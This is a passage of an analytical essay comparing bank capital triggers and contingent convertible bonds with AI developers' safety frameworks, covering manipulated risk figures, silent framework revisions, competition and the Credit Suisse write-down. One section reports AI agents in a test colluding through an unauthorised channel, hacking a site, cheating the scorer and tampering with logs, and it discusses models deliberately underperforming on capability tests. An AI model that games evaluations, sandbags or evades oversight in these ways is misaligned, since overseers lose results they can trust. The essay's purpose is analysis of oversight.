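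Banks could also save capital by under-reporting their risk, despite the penalties. A bank had to hold capital of at least three times its ten-day value at risk, and penalties could raise that multiplier to at most four. If the true figure is 100, an honest bank needs capital of 300. A bank that reports 70 needs 210, or 280 at the highest multiplier. Without further action by the supervisor, any understatement of more than a quarter saves capital even after the bank is caught. The savings were modest for most banks, however. In 2008 the whole requirement for trading risk averaged 4.1% of their Tier 1 capital (common equity plus AT1).

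Loans usually matter more than trading. *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2014) used confidential American data on 14,870 loans, each made jointly by several lenders. It compared the probabilities of default that fifteen banks reported for the same borrowers at the same time, between 2010 and 2013. Banks with less capital tended to report lower probabilities. The gap between a bank with little capital and one with plenty could reach a percentage point, enough to improve the capital ratio on a typical loan portfolio by as much as a third, for example from 9% to 12%.

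The pattern also held within individual banks as their capital changed, and it was stronger for privately held companies, where banks have more discretion. Both findings make it less likely that these banks were just more optimistic. The weaker banks' estimates also did less to explain the interest rates on the loans, as we would expect if the banks set prices using different numbers from the ones they gave regulators. The published version, *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (2018), also concludes that banks under-report risk.

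In *The Manipulation of Basel Risk-Weights*, Mariathasan and Merrouche (2013) studied 115 banks in 21 countries from 2004 to 2010 to see what happened when regulators let banks use their own models. After approval, average risk-weighted assets fell from 51.5% to 48.6% of total assets, which would raise the average bank's capital ratio from 10.6% to 11.2%. A proportional change would raise the example bank's ratio from 5.0% to 5.3%, above its trigger.

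Regulators had expected some of this decline, because better models should find some loans safer than the old weights implied. But the decline was largest at banks with little capital. It was also smaller in countries with stronger external auditing and larger where a supervisor had many such banks to watch, whereas honest errors should not depend on oversight. Among banks that later failed or needed a rescue, reported risk rose beforehand at those still using standard weights but not at those using their own models. At the weakest banks using their own models, it fell.

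The evidence is less clear on whether banks had simply moved into safer loans. Controlling for loan types cut the sample to 148 observations, and the average effect was no longer statistically significant, but it remained for weakly capitalised banks. Mariathasan and Merrouche conclude that manipulation explains part of the decline.

### From capital ratios to CoCo triggers

These studies and the Lehman case show that banks have manipulated capital figures, but not that any bank did so to prevent a CoCo from converting. Lehman failed before the first CoCo was issued, and much of the studies' data comes from before the bonds were common. Few banks have been close enough to a 5.125% trigger to need to avoid it. In the studies, banks manipulated their figures to meet regulators' requirements with less capital.

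A bank near its trigger could use the same methods, but the terms of the bond affect whether it would want to. Shareholders facing heavy dilution would want to keep the reported ratio up, while shareholders of a bank with a write-down bond gain when the trigger is met. In Derksen and colleagues' pricing model, shareholders who are free to choose the terms issue bonds that benefit them at conversion. They would then have less reason to hide losses to avoid the trigger, though the bank's managers might still fear for their jobs. With a market trigger, investors could also try to set it off by short-selling the shares.

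A bank cannot change the rule on its own after issuing the bond, but regulators decide how to calculate the ratio, and banks lobby them. Mariathasan and Merrouche note that much of the lobbying before the second Basel rules aimed at lower capital charges. A trigger can therefore become easier to avoid even if the number in the contract stays the same.

### What an AI developer can choose

Regulators have not defined a standard measure of dangerous AI capabilities, so a developer has more choices to make than a bank. It chooses the tests, how much effort to put into them, when to run them, and which versions of a model to include, and it interprets the results. Public evidence about these choices comes mostly from changes in the wording of developers' frameworks. *Silent Revision* (Zhu 2026) compares successive versions of the frameworks and quotes many of the changes.

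The choice of tests and the rule for combining them both matter a great deal. Suppose a developer runs five independent tests, each with a 30% chance of a worrying result. If one worrying result is enough to cross the threshold, the chance of crossing it is 83%. If all five results must be worrying, the chance is about 0.2%. xAI used to require a dishonesty rate below 50% on a test called MASK before deploying a system. In June 2026 it replaced this requirement with a general statement about acceptable risk, which allows it to choose the evidence later.

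The developer also chooses how much effort to put into elicitation. Anthropic's policy has set no minimum since the company dropped its 1% rule in 2024.

Anthropic has also changed its rule on when to assess models. It used to require a full assessment when a model had at least four times the "effective compute" of the last one assessed, or when six months of improvements had accumulated. In February 2026 it replaced this rule with Risk Reports every three to six months. Anthropic explained the new schedule in its announcement but did not mention that it had dropped the fourfold rule. That rule would have required more frequent assessments if progress sped up, but the new schedule does not adjust to the pace of progress.

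A company also decides which models its framework covers. Under a footnote in OpenAI's 2025 framework, models that the company makes by fine-tuning or compressing a model below its High threshold will ordinarily need no additional safety measures. This is sensible for a single small change, but several can add up. If a model scores 74 where danger begins at 80, and each of three successive versions adds 3 points, the last one scores 83. The word "ordinarily" does leave OpenAI free to test again. Meta made a broader change in March 2025, when it removed a few words from its framework without changing the version number. The framework had covered models that matched or exceeded the most advanced ones, and afterwards it covered only those that exceeded them.

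Several companies have also become less specific about who interprets the results. Google DeepMind replaced three named councils with its "appropriate governance function". OpenAI had promised to keep giving outside researchers and governments access to its models for testing, but a clause now leaves third-party evaluation to OpenAI's discretion.

All of these are documented changes to the rules, and most give the developer more freedom. They do not show that a company chose a test, a date or a model version to stay below a threshold. Evidence of that would probably have to come from inside the company, as it did at Lehman, where Valukas could read staff emails about using Repo 105 to meet their targets.

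AI developers also have more mixed incentives than banks. A bank nearly always benefits from looking safer, but an AI company wants customers to know how capable its models are. It would struggle to advertise the best programming model on the market while claiming that the model was bad at hacking. The incentive to show capability is weaker in biology, because few customers would notice if a company understated what its model knew about pathogens.

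Errors in a developer's assessment are also harder to catch than errors in a bank's estimates. Begley and colleagues could compare banks' estimates with trading results for every working day. If a developer wrongly decides that its model cannot help a terrorist, the mistake may go unnoticed for years, until an attack reveals it.

### What "Silent Revision" found

Zhu collected 43 versions of twelve developers' frameworks, together with each developer's own account of what it had changed. Seven developers had published at least two numbered versions. Zhu examined 12 pairs of consecutive versions, tracing each commitment from the older text to the newer one and then looking for new commitments. This produced 710 entries, ranging from firm promises to statements that a company "may" do something.

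A change counted as material if it altered a commitment's scope, threshold, or consequence, who had to act, how binding it was, or what the developer would disclose. Rewording that left the commitment equally strong did not count. The study's test for each material change was whether someone who read only the developer's account would know that this commitment had changed, and in which direction.

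Some accounts of the changes were incomplete. Microsoft had promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months, then changed this to at least every twelve. Its changelog mentioned "adjusting the update cadence" but not that the reviews had become less frequent. Zhu calls this a partial announcement.

Eight of the pairs came with an account of the changes, and they contained 392 material changes. The accounts identified 140 of these, hinted at 134 and did not mention 118. The study's headline figure, that 64% of changes were silent, combines the last two groups. Counting only the changes that were not mentioned gives 30%. The other four pairs were from xAI, which published no account of its changes.

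Triggers and consequences did a little better than average:

| Type of commitment | Material changes with an account | Identified | Hinted at | Not mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triggers and thresholds | 60 | 40% | 42% | 18% |
| Consequences of a result | 57 | 47% | 25% | 28% |
| Test methods | 58 | 28% | 31% | 41% |
| Governance | 67 | 22% | 42% | 36% |
| All types in the study | 392 | 36% | 34% | 30% |

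These numbers include changes in both directions, and the groups are too small to compare with much confidence. But readers could not count on learning about a change to a trigger. One of Google DeepMind's thresholds had referred to AI progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates". The company announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions in the next version, but that version removed both the number and the baseline and said only "from historical rates".

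The biggest unmentioned change to the consequences of crossing a threshold was in Anthropic's policy. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced its original promise to pause scaling or delay new models with a promise to "act promptly to reduce interim risk" until the required safeguards were in place. A narrower promise to pause training remained until February 2026, when Anthropic openly explained why it was dropping its unilateral commitments. Other companies have announced major changes plainly. For example, Meta's changelog stated that its response to a "high" risk had changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations".

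### Are the frameworks getting weaker?

Of the 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened or removed the commitment or moved it to another document. Developers also added 173 commitments, and including these lowers the share to 48%. Counting may not be the right approach anyway, since a new promise to publish a report does not make up for a lost promise to stop training.

Zhu also found that 70% of the weakened commitments counted as silent under the broad definition, compared with 52% of the strengthened ones. Under the narrow definition the figures were 33% and 30%, a difference that could easily be chance. Developers therefore seem to be vaguer about the commitments they weaken, but there is little sign that they omit them more often. The study draws no conclusion about intent, and the people who write changelogs may just be more interested in new features.

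Some of the figures depend heavily on judgement. A Claude model did the first round of coding, and the study's author reviewed the disputed entries. The other coders who checked the work were also Claude models, which are made by one of the companies in the study. They agreed well on which commitments had changed, but less well on whether an account announced a change or only hinted at it. The narrow measure of silence was 53% in an earlier round of coding and is now 30%, while the broad measure only fell from 67% to 64%. The finding that accounts fail to identify most changes is therefore more reliable than the exact share they omit.

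The sample also leaves out five revisions for which Anthropic published a *redline*, a copy with every edit marked. Including them would lower the overall rate. Anthropic did not publish a redline for its largest revision, in February 2026. The announcement and related texts totaled more than 14,000 words but identified only 28 of the 86 material changes.

As Stelling and colleagues point out, a company may also tighten its internal procedures while simplifying its public document, or the reverse. The study measures how well outsiders can follow the rules, not how safely a company behaves. But outsiders can hardly hold a company to a promise if they don't know whether it still applies. California's law requires large developers to publish a justification when they materially change their frameworks. Zhu would have them list every material change and its direction, because a company can justify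 a revision in general terms without saying what it has changed. A bank that wanted a lower trigger on its CoCo would have to show its investors the new number.

### When the model affects its own score

People in a bank can falsify its capital ratio, but its loans cannot. An AI model can influence the result of its own evaluation.

The clearest example comes from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks largely on their own, broke into Hugging Face during a test. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board, although each was supposed to work in isolation. About 700 took part in the attack. They seem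 to have mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a summary of the report, that the agents found a universal way to cheat on the test, ExploitGym, within four hours. They then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept the false results, and tried to tamper with the logs. The equivalent in banking would be a loan book that tried to edit the spreadsheet used to calculate the bank's capital ratio.

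The agents were trying to get a higher score. For a capability threshold, an inflated score is less dangerous than a deflated one because it would bring in safeguards too early. The attack also revealed more about the agents' hacking ability than a good score would have. But it left OpenAI with test results it could not trust, and a developer then has to rerun the test or decide without it.

An error in the other direction would be worse. Models can sometimes recognise that they are being tested and perform below their real ability. The low score could then make a model appear to be below a threshold it has already crossed.

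In principle, a model could underperform on a test without any plan to escape control. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores a model's attempts at a task, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model might learn from this to give graders whatever they seem to want. The same tendency that helps it score well on a programming test could then make it score badly on a weapons test, if the people running that test seemed to want it to fail.

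Ordinary safety margins offer limited protection against a model that holds back on tests. Averaging four independent runs reduces a standard error of 5 points to 2.5, which makes the developer more confident in the result. But if the model holds back 20 points on every run, the average is still 20 points too low.

The existing procedures are also better at catching scores that are too high than scores that are too low. At OpenAI and Google DeepMind, a worrying test result leads to further work, such as expert testing or a closer assessment. A reassuring result usually leads to less scrutiny, and it also lets the company release its model on time. Unlike Lehman's managers, the developer would need to be suspicious of reassuring results.

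## Can a trigger worsen the danger it responds to?

A trigger can do harm if its consequence worsens the problem that set it off, even when nobody tampers with the measurement or the threshold. The standard example in finance is the death spiral, in which a falling share price leads to more new shares, and the prospect of more new shares lowers the price again.

Suppose a company with 100 shares has issued a note for 500 that converts into shares at the current share price. The number of new shares is 500 divided by that price.

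| Share price at conversion | New shares | Portion the old shareholders keep |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 67% |
| 5 | 100 | 50% |
| 2 | 250 | 29% |

In every row the noteholders receive shares worth 500 at the day's price, so a low price hurts only the old shareholders. If those shareholders expect the price to fall before conversion, they have a reason to sell immediately. Their selling lowers the price, so the note would convert into more shares, which gives the remaining shareholders a stronger reason to sell.

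This arithmetic alone will not take the price to zero. Say the company is worth 1,500 before subtracting the note, which makes each share worth 10. If a panic halves the price and the note converts at 5, the 1,500 is split among 200 shares, so each is worth 7.50. The old shareholders permanently lose a quarter of their money, even if the panic passes. But anyone who knows the company's value should buy a share worth 7.50 when it trades at 5. The price will keep falling only if investors doubt that value or someone gains by pushing the price down.

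### Short selling and the fixed price

The noteholder can gain in this way. Selling a share *short* means borrowing it, selling it and returning an identical share later, which makes a profit if the price falls in the meantime. Suppose the noteholder sells 50 borrowed shares at an average of 7.50, raising 375 and driving the price from 10 down to 5. The note then converts at 5 into 100 shares. The noteholder returns 50 of them to the lender and sells the other 50 for 250, for a total of 625. Converting at a price of 10 and selling the shares would have raised 500.

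If the conversion price is instead fixed at 10, the note converts into 50 shares whatever the market price. After the same short sales, the holder needs all 50 to repay the lender and is left with 375, so the holder has lost 125 by driving down the price. The loop also stops at its first step, because a lower price creates no extra shares. A floor under the conversion price gives partial protection. With a floor of 5, the old shareholders always keep at least half of the company.

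In *Death Spiral Convertibles*, Hillion and Vermaelen (2001) studied companies that left the conversion price floating, and found 487 such issues by 277 firms before August 1998. Most of these notes were more generous to holders than the one above, because they converted at a discount to the average, or sometimes the lowest, share price over a preceding period. With a 20% discount, a holder could turn $1,000 into $1,250 of shares at any share price. In one of their examples, short selling raises the holder's gain from 25% to 35%.

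People who bought the issuers' ordinary shares lost an average of 34% in the following year. The return was negative in 85% of cases, even though this was during one of the strongest bull markets in American history.

Casmyn, a gold-mining company, issued $32 million of these securities in April 1997. The discount rose over time from 8.5% to 39%, and the contract applied it to the lowest share price in a period that lengthened from 15 days to 60. Within ten months the share price had fallen from $10 to 25 cents, and the number of shares had grown from 13 million to 40 million. The number eventually reached 300 million, the most the company was authorized to issue, and Casmyn filed for bankruptcy in December 1999.

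Casmyn had other problems, including lawsuits accusing its chief executive of wasting the company's assets. Companies tended to sell these notes when they could not get ordinary financing, so the 34% reflects the effects of both the contracts and bad businesses. Hillion and Vermaelen found that the issuers' profitability fell relative to similar companies. But a bigger discount still predicted worse share returns after they allowed for profitability, which suggests that the contracts also contributed. The published version, *Death spiral convertibles* (2004), supports the explanation that the contracts encouraged short selling.

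Banks have mostly avoided this design in their CoCos. Many CoCos create no new shares, and those that convert often have a fixed conversion price or a floor on it. Holders also cannot choose when to convert, and an accounting trigger does not respond directly to the share price.

### Alarm that spreads between banks

CoCos have also caused trouble without a trigger being met. In February 2016 investors panicked about Deutsche Bank's CoCos. Melin and Panjwani (2024), in *Optimal Design of Contingent Capital*, cite earlier work by Glasserman and Nouri, who found that investors feared the bank would be unable to pay interest on the bonds but did not think conversion was likely. The right to skip interest is supposed to help a weak bank save money, but the prospect that a bank might use it frightened investors. Holders of other banks' AT1 bonds had reason to worry too, because their bonds gave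 the issuer the same right.

The alarm of March 2023 followed an actual write-down. The Swiss authorities arranged for UBS to buy Credit Suisse and cancelled CoCos with a face value of $17 billion, while shareholders kept $3 billion. Until then, an index of CoCos had moved closely with an index of risky American corporate bonds. The two diverged sharply on the day of the announcement, and the gap was still wide in January 2024, when Melin and Panjwani's data end.

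Holders of Banco Popular's CoCos had also lost everything, in 2017, but the wider market hardly reacted. The obvious difference is that Banco Popular's shareholders lost everything too. After Credit Suisse, investors in other banks' CoCos had to consider whether they might also lose their money before shareholders did. The Bank of England, the ECB and other European regulators had to reaffirm that AT1 bonds rank above shares in their jurisdictions.

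Some of the gap may reflect worry about banks in general, since the comparison index covers many kinds of corporate bonds. But the timing suggests that the write-down was the main cause. If so, investors were alarmed by what they had learned about the rules, and clearer rules might have prevented much of that alarm.

### When shareholders gain from the trigger

A write-down can also encourage the risk-taking that leads to it. Suppose a bank's assets exceed its other debts by 20. It owes 10 on a CoCo, which leaves its shareholders with equity of 10. Its managers can make a bet with equal chances of gaining 5 and losing 7, for an average loss of 1. If the bet fails, equity falls to 3, below the CoCo's trigger of 4.

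| Type of bond | Shareholders have, if the bet succeeds | If it fails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bond | 15 | 3 | 9 |
| CoCo that converts into 90% of the shares | 15 | 1.3 | 8.15 |
| CoCo that the bank cancels completely | 15 | 13 | 14 |

Shareholders who refuse the bet keep 10. They should therefore refuse it if the bank has an ordinary bond, and they have even more reason to refuse if conversion would dilute them. If the bond would instead be written down, they should accept. They then end up better off even when the bet fails, because cancelling a debt of 10 more than makes up for a loss of 7.

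The CoCo in this example is as large as the bank's equity, which exaggerates the effect. A bank with a CET1 ratio of 11% would have to lose equity worth nearly 6% of its risk-weighted assets to reach a trigger of 5.125%. If its AT1 is worth 1.5% of those assets, cancelling it would recover only about a quarter of the loss, so shareholders would have no good reason to seek a write-down. The incentive is more serious when a bank is already in trouble, because a regulator can then write down the bonds long before the ratio reaches 5.125%.

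*CoCo-Induced Collapse and Bank Equity Returns* (Allen, Golfari and Won, 2023) looked for this incentive in the share prices of banks in 28 countries that issued CoCos between 2009 and 2021. It sorted the bonds by how much value a trigger would transfer to shareholders. When a bank announced a bond from the third that favoured shareholders least, its shares did 2.2% worse than expected over 29 days. When a bank that already had a large amount of CoCos announced one that favoured shareholders, its shares did about 5% better. The banks' estimated contribution to risk across the financial system fell only when they issued the most dilutive bonds, by about 22% relative to the sample average.

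These results are stronger evidence that investors value the transfer than that banks gamble to obtain it. By contrast, an earlier study by Avdjiev and colleagues found that in advanced economies, the cost of insuring a bank's debt against default fell after the bank issued CoCos, most clearly when the bonds had high triggers. But that cost could fall even if the bank took the same risks as before, because a CoCo absorbs losses that would otherwise reach the insured debt.

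Allen and colleagues also apply their argument to Credit Suisse, which by 2021 had replaced its last convertible CoCos with ones that would be cancelled completely if triggered. They suggest that this gave shareholders a reason to let the bank fail, but the events are hard to read that way. A regulator declared the bank non-viable, and the share price fell after the takeover was announced, so the deal was worse than shareholders had expected. They were better off with $3 billion than with nothing, but that doesn't mean they wanted the bank to collapse.

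### A loop made by competitors

The literal death spiral, in which each new share issued at a low price makes the old ones worth less, does not carry over to AI commitments. Carrying out a commitment does not change the ability that triggered it. Filtering dangerous requests does not make a model better at biology, and guarding its weights more closely does not make it better at hacking.

Investors have not panicked either. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its alignment and the security of its weights. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company's shares rose about 7% when the market opened. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it suggests a parallel with the write-down bonds. If customers and investors treat a model's danger as a sign of its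 power, a developer could profit from announcing that it had crossed a threshold, which would make it more willing to admit a crossing and less afraid of causing one.

Competition creates a more serious loop. A developer that stops to build safeguards falls behind those that carry on. Stopping again then does it more harm and has less effect on what the most capable models can do, so the developer has less reason to keep its promise.

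In *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, a post on the forum LessWrong, StanislavKrym (2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing that a few months at most usually separate the leading American developers, and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds 6–12 months. A company with a three-month lead would lose half of it in a six-week delay and the rest in a second one.

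Banks face some of the same pressure, since a bank that keeps more capital than its competitors may earn less on it. But a bank cannot revise its CoCo in response to a competitor's lower trigger, and the Basel minimum limits how low any trigger can be.

### Clauses about what rivals do

Some AI developers' frameworks account for competitive pressure. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the overall risk has changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. It must also keep its own safeguards at a more protective level.

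A clause that lets developers weaken their safeguards when a competitor's are weaker can spread one company's carelessness to others. Suppose three developers have safeguards that rate 90, 80 and 70 out of 100, and the third cuts its own to 40. If the other two may go as low as 10 points above the weakest, both can drop to 50. The process then stops unless the third cuts again. Because the damage passes from one company to another without growing at each step, it is more like the alarm that spread from Credit Suisse than a death spiral.

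Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its policy went further. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company's first policy, which described an implicit duty to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if Anthropic's progress outran its ability to follow its safety procedures. The 2024 version replaced much of the detail, but Anthropic still summarised it as a commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards".

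Version 3.0 separated what Anthropic would do on its own from what it recommended for the whole industry. Anthropic wrote of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". An appendix listed what Anthropic would do in response to its competitors. The last row of the table describes a case that the appendix left out.

| Situation | What Anthropic promised in version 3.0 |
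|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make that argument | To match or exceed their overall protection, and delay until it can |
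| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| Competitors are close behind or ahead, and at least one has weak safeguards | No promise to delay |

"Highly capable" referred to models that could roughly double the pace of AI progress, so the promises to delay did not apply to a model that was dangerous only because it could help someone make a biological weapon. The promises also omitted the case that worried Anthropic most, in which it would pause while others went ahead. Anthropic wrote that this problem had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for. With leading companies only a few months apart, it would rarely have clear evidence that it was alone, and a single careless competitor would keep the second promise from applying.

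The second promise can also work in the public's favour. If every leading developer adopted it and could verify what the others were doing, each would have to stay careful as long as the rest did. But if one became careless, none would be bound to delay. Either situation could sustain itself, much as a bond with a market trigger can make two different share prices possible for its issuer.

### Anthropic's reasons

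Anthropic called the difficulty a collective action problem. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. It cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation in a statement to Business Insider that Firstpost reproduces.

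Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes a board member who preferred flexible responses over "tying [ourselves] to the mast". The phrase comes from the story of Odysseus, who had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could not steer towards the Sirens when he heard them. Flannery proposed automatic conversion for the same reason.

An example shows when Anthropic's argument holds. Suppose a careful developer and a rival have a million users each. The rival's users create 3 units of danger, and the careful developer's users would create 2 if it released a new model without the promised safeguards, for a total of 5. If the developer holds the model back, the total is 3 if all its users wait and 6 if they all move to the rival. Holding back is therefore more dangerous than releasing the model if more than two-thirds of the developer's users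 move to the rival.

The argument that holding back a model can increase the total danger assumes that the careful developer's model is safer than the rival's even without the safeguards. The old promise to hold back applied only when the safeguards were not ready. If the two models are equally dangerous, holding back cannot increase the total danger, however many customers switch to the rival. For this kind of danger, the argument is therefore weakest in the situation the promise was meant for.

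The case is stronger when it concerns who leads the field in the long run. RogerDearnaley, replying to StanislavKrym's post, gives an illustration in which AI has about an 80% chance of turning out well if Anthropic develops it quickly and 60% if someone else in the race does. On those odds, Anthropic would lower the chance of a good outcome by stopping alone. But each leading developer can make the same calculation with itself as the careful one. All of them then continue, even if they would all prefer that everyone stopped.

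Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that competition can also improve safety, in what he calls a "Race to the Top". He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them. After a few do, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He admits that this works best for a leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic therefore encourages its rivals to race towards both superintelligence and better safety. He thinks this is a poor trade because he considers even Anthropic's standards badly inadequate.

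Withdrawn promises can spread the way good practices do. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reports that many outside observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and asks why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic could not.

### The November statement and the voluntary delay

The dispute became much more public on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which the Center for AI Safety organised, accuses the company of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. It says Anthropic has "quietly weakened its safety pledges" and "is not a safe AI company". Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) counted more than 1,000 signatories six days later in *AISN #86*. One of them is the economist Oliver Hart, who proposed a trigger for banks with Luigi Zingales in 2011 that would depend on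 the cost of insuring the banks' debt.

The statement doesn't name the pledges it means, but *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the organisers cite the February decision. "Quietly" is a poor description of that decision, since Anthropic announced and explained it. The word better fits some of the other changes, such as the 2024 change to the original promise to pause, which Zhu found missing from Anthropic's own account. The more substantial criticism is that the company dropped a burdensome promise before it had to keep it, while still benefiting from its reputation for caution.

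Twelve days after the statement, Anthropic announced the delay to its next model. Its policy no longer required it to pause, but in April the company had clarified that it remained free to do so whenever it thought this appropriate. Amodei wrote that no safety incident had prompted the delay, and Nolan reports that the delay could last longer if the company was not satisfied with its progress by January. Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others.

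Anthropic slowed down in a close race without a rule that forced it to, which counts against the strongest version of the competitive loop. But it chose the timing and length of the delay, and outsiders cannot easily tell what the company gave up by delaying. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had simply finished one stage of training and would have spent the time on the next stage anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a deception.

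A related proposal gives a better idea of how much caution is lost to competition. Amodei wants developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait on its own, less than a quarter of the shortest period he wants for everyone. There may be practical reasons to start with a short trial, but it is also what we would expect from a company that is willing to slow down much more if its competitors do too.

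In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) thinks the competitors that matter include China, and that making the risk very low would take many years of slower development. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try to negotiate a joint slowdown. On his view, stopping first could give a rival a reason to stop too. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. Much of their disagreement is about how rivals would respond, which a company cannot settle by making a commitment.

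### Do harsh consequences make developers less honest?

Competition means a developer loses more by stopping, which gives it more reason to avoid finding that it must stop. Many dangerous abilities come with useful ones, such as writing software, which the developer will want to keep improving. It would therefore usually lose less by running a weaker test, or interpreting the results generously, than by not building the dangerous ability.

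A harsher consequence for crossing a capability threshold can give a developer more reason to hide the crossing. Suppose that admitting it would cost the developer 100, because it would have to halt training. If it hides the crossing, it has a 10% chance of exposure, after which it must halt anyway and pay a penalty of 200. Hiding then costs 30 on average (10% of 300), so a developer that cares only about money will hide. If the consequence is instead preparation costing 10, with the same penalty and chance of exposure, hiding costs 21 on average (10% of 210), so the same developer will admit the crossing.

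The banking evidence fits this reasoning fairly well. Banks with little capital tended to under-report their risks, but Begley and colleagues found far fewer breaches at banks that had more to lose from another one. Harsh consequences seem to encourage false reports when they follow from a dangerous condition, and to discourage them when they follow from inaccurate reporting. Harsh consequences can also deter the officials who are supposed to act, as APRA feared in Australia.

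AI companies' record with triggers is too short to settle the question. Anthropic published its sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 even though it had not found that the model crossed the threshold, as one would expect when the consequence is mild. But OpenAI declared GPT-6 Astra Critical under a rule that called for a halt to development, so a harsh consequence does not always prevent an honest finding.

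A harsh consequence can also lead a company to change or remove the rule, as OpenAI's rewrite during the Astra case and Anthropic's removal of its promise to pause suggest.

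## What happens when someone has discretion over the trigger?

An official or a company can decide case by case when a consequence should apply, instead of following a fixed rule. Banking regulators have this power partly because banks can fail while their capital ratios still look adequate, as Washington Mutual and Banco Popular did. Under the non-viability clause in AT1 bonds, a regulator can impose losses on the holders even when those ratios look adequate.

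A regulator with discretion over the trigger may put off using it until most of the damage is done, especially if politicians or the public would blame it for acting. It may also claim a power it doesn't have. Credit Suisse's bondholders have argued in court since 2023 that the Swiss regulator did this. AI developers' frameworks leave even more to discretion, and most of it belongs to the company that wants to sell the model.

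### Why officials wait

Supervisors sometimes let a weak bank carry on in the hope that it will recover, which economists call *forbearance*. Suppose closing a bank today would cost 5 billion. If the supervisor waits, there is a 70% chance that the bank recovers at no cost and a 30% chance that it collapses and costs 20 billion. Waiting costs 6 billion on average, so the supervisor should close the bank. But the public would see the 5 billion loss without seeing any collapse that the closure had prevented. A supervisor who waits will look wise seven times out of ten, and in the other three may have left the job before the bank fails.

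American regulators let many insolvent savings and loan associations stay open in the 1980s, and the losses grew. Congress passed the 1991 law on prompt corrective action partly to reduce regulators' discretion.

Officials also have a better reason to wait. Depositors will run as soon as a regulator calls a bank non-viable, so the regulator needs a buyer or a closure plan before it announces anything. That often means waiting for a weekend, and by then the bank may be nearly out of cash.

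Martino, Nigro and Vos (2024), in *CoCos in Europe*, argue that CoCos should absorb losses well before depositors start to run. They count Credit Suisse as the only case in which CoCos fully absorbed losses while the bank was still operating, and by then the run had already started. They would make the bonds easier to trigger and give banks less freedom over the terms. If that proves impossible, they would abolish the bonds and require more equity.

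### Credit Suisse's last week

The Swiss Federal Administrative Court (Bundesverwaltungsgericht) describes Credit Suisse's collapse in detail in its judgment in the bondholders' case, *B-2334/2023* (2025). A series of costly incidents had damaged the bank's reputation, and customers began withdrawing large sums in October 2022. Withdrawals picked up again in early March 2023, during a banking crisis in the United States, and accelerated from 13 March.

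On 15 March, the Swiss National Bank and the Swiss Financial Market Supervisory Authority (FINMA) announced that Credit Suisse still met its capital and liquidity requirements. Over the next two days, the central bank granted Credit Suisse credit lines of about 68 billion Swiss francs (CHF). The Federal Council, Switzerland's government, issued an emergency ordinance that allowed further loans, some with a federal guarantee.

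The loans did not restore confidence. FINMA still considered Credit Suisse solvent, but expected its main bank to become non-viable early the following week for lack of cash. Over the weekend the authorities arranged for UBS to take over Credit Suisse. Shareholders would receive UBS shares worth about CHF 3 billion, while holders of Credit Suisse's AT1 bonds, with a face value of about CHF 16.5 billion, would get nothing.

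Credit Suisse itself objected to the write-down, as the court's timeline for Sunday 19 March shows:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 16:24 | Credit Suisse urges FINMA not to trigger the bonds |
| 18:24 | FINMA replies that it will order the write-down unless the bank starts it immediately |
| 18:44 | Credit Suisse asks for a formal order |
| 20:00 | The Federal Council adds Article 5a to the emergency ordinance, authorising FINMA to order write-downs of AT1 |
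| 22:01 | FINMA emails the order |

In its first email, Credit Suisse argued that it was short of cash and that cancelling the bonds would not bring in any. It called the write-down "a gift of ca CHF 16bn" to UBS's shareholders, because the takeover price did not reflect it, and warned that this was putting the deal at risk.

FINMA had announced that it intended to order the write-down more than an hour and a half before the ordinance gave it the power to do so. It later argued that the bond contract and existing law had also allowed the write-down. The order took effect at once, and FINMA specified that an appeal would not suspend it. Credit Suisse carried it out the next day. The bank also asked FINMA to spare similar instruments it had given its staff as pay, but FINMA refused.

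### What the contract allowed

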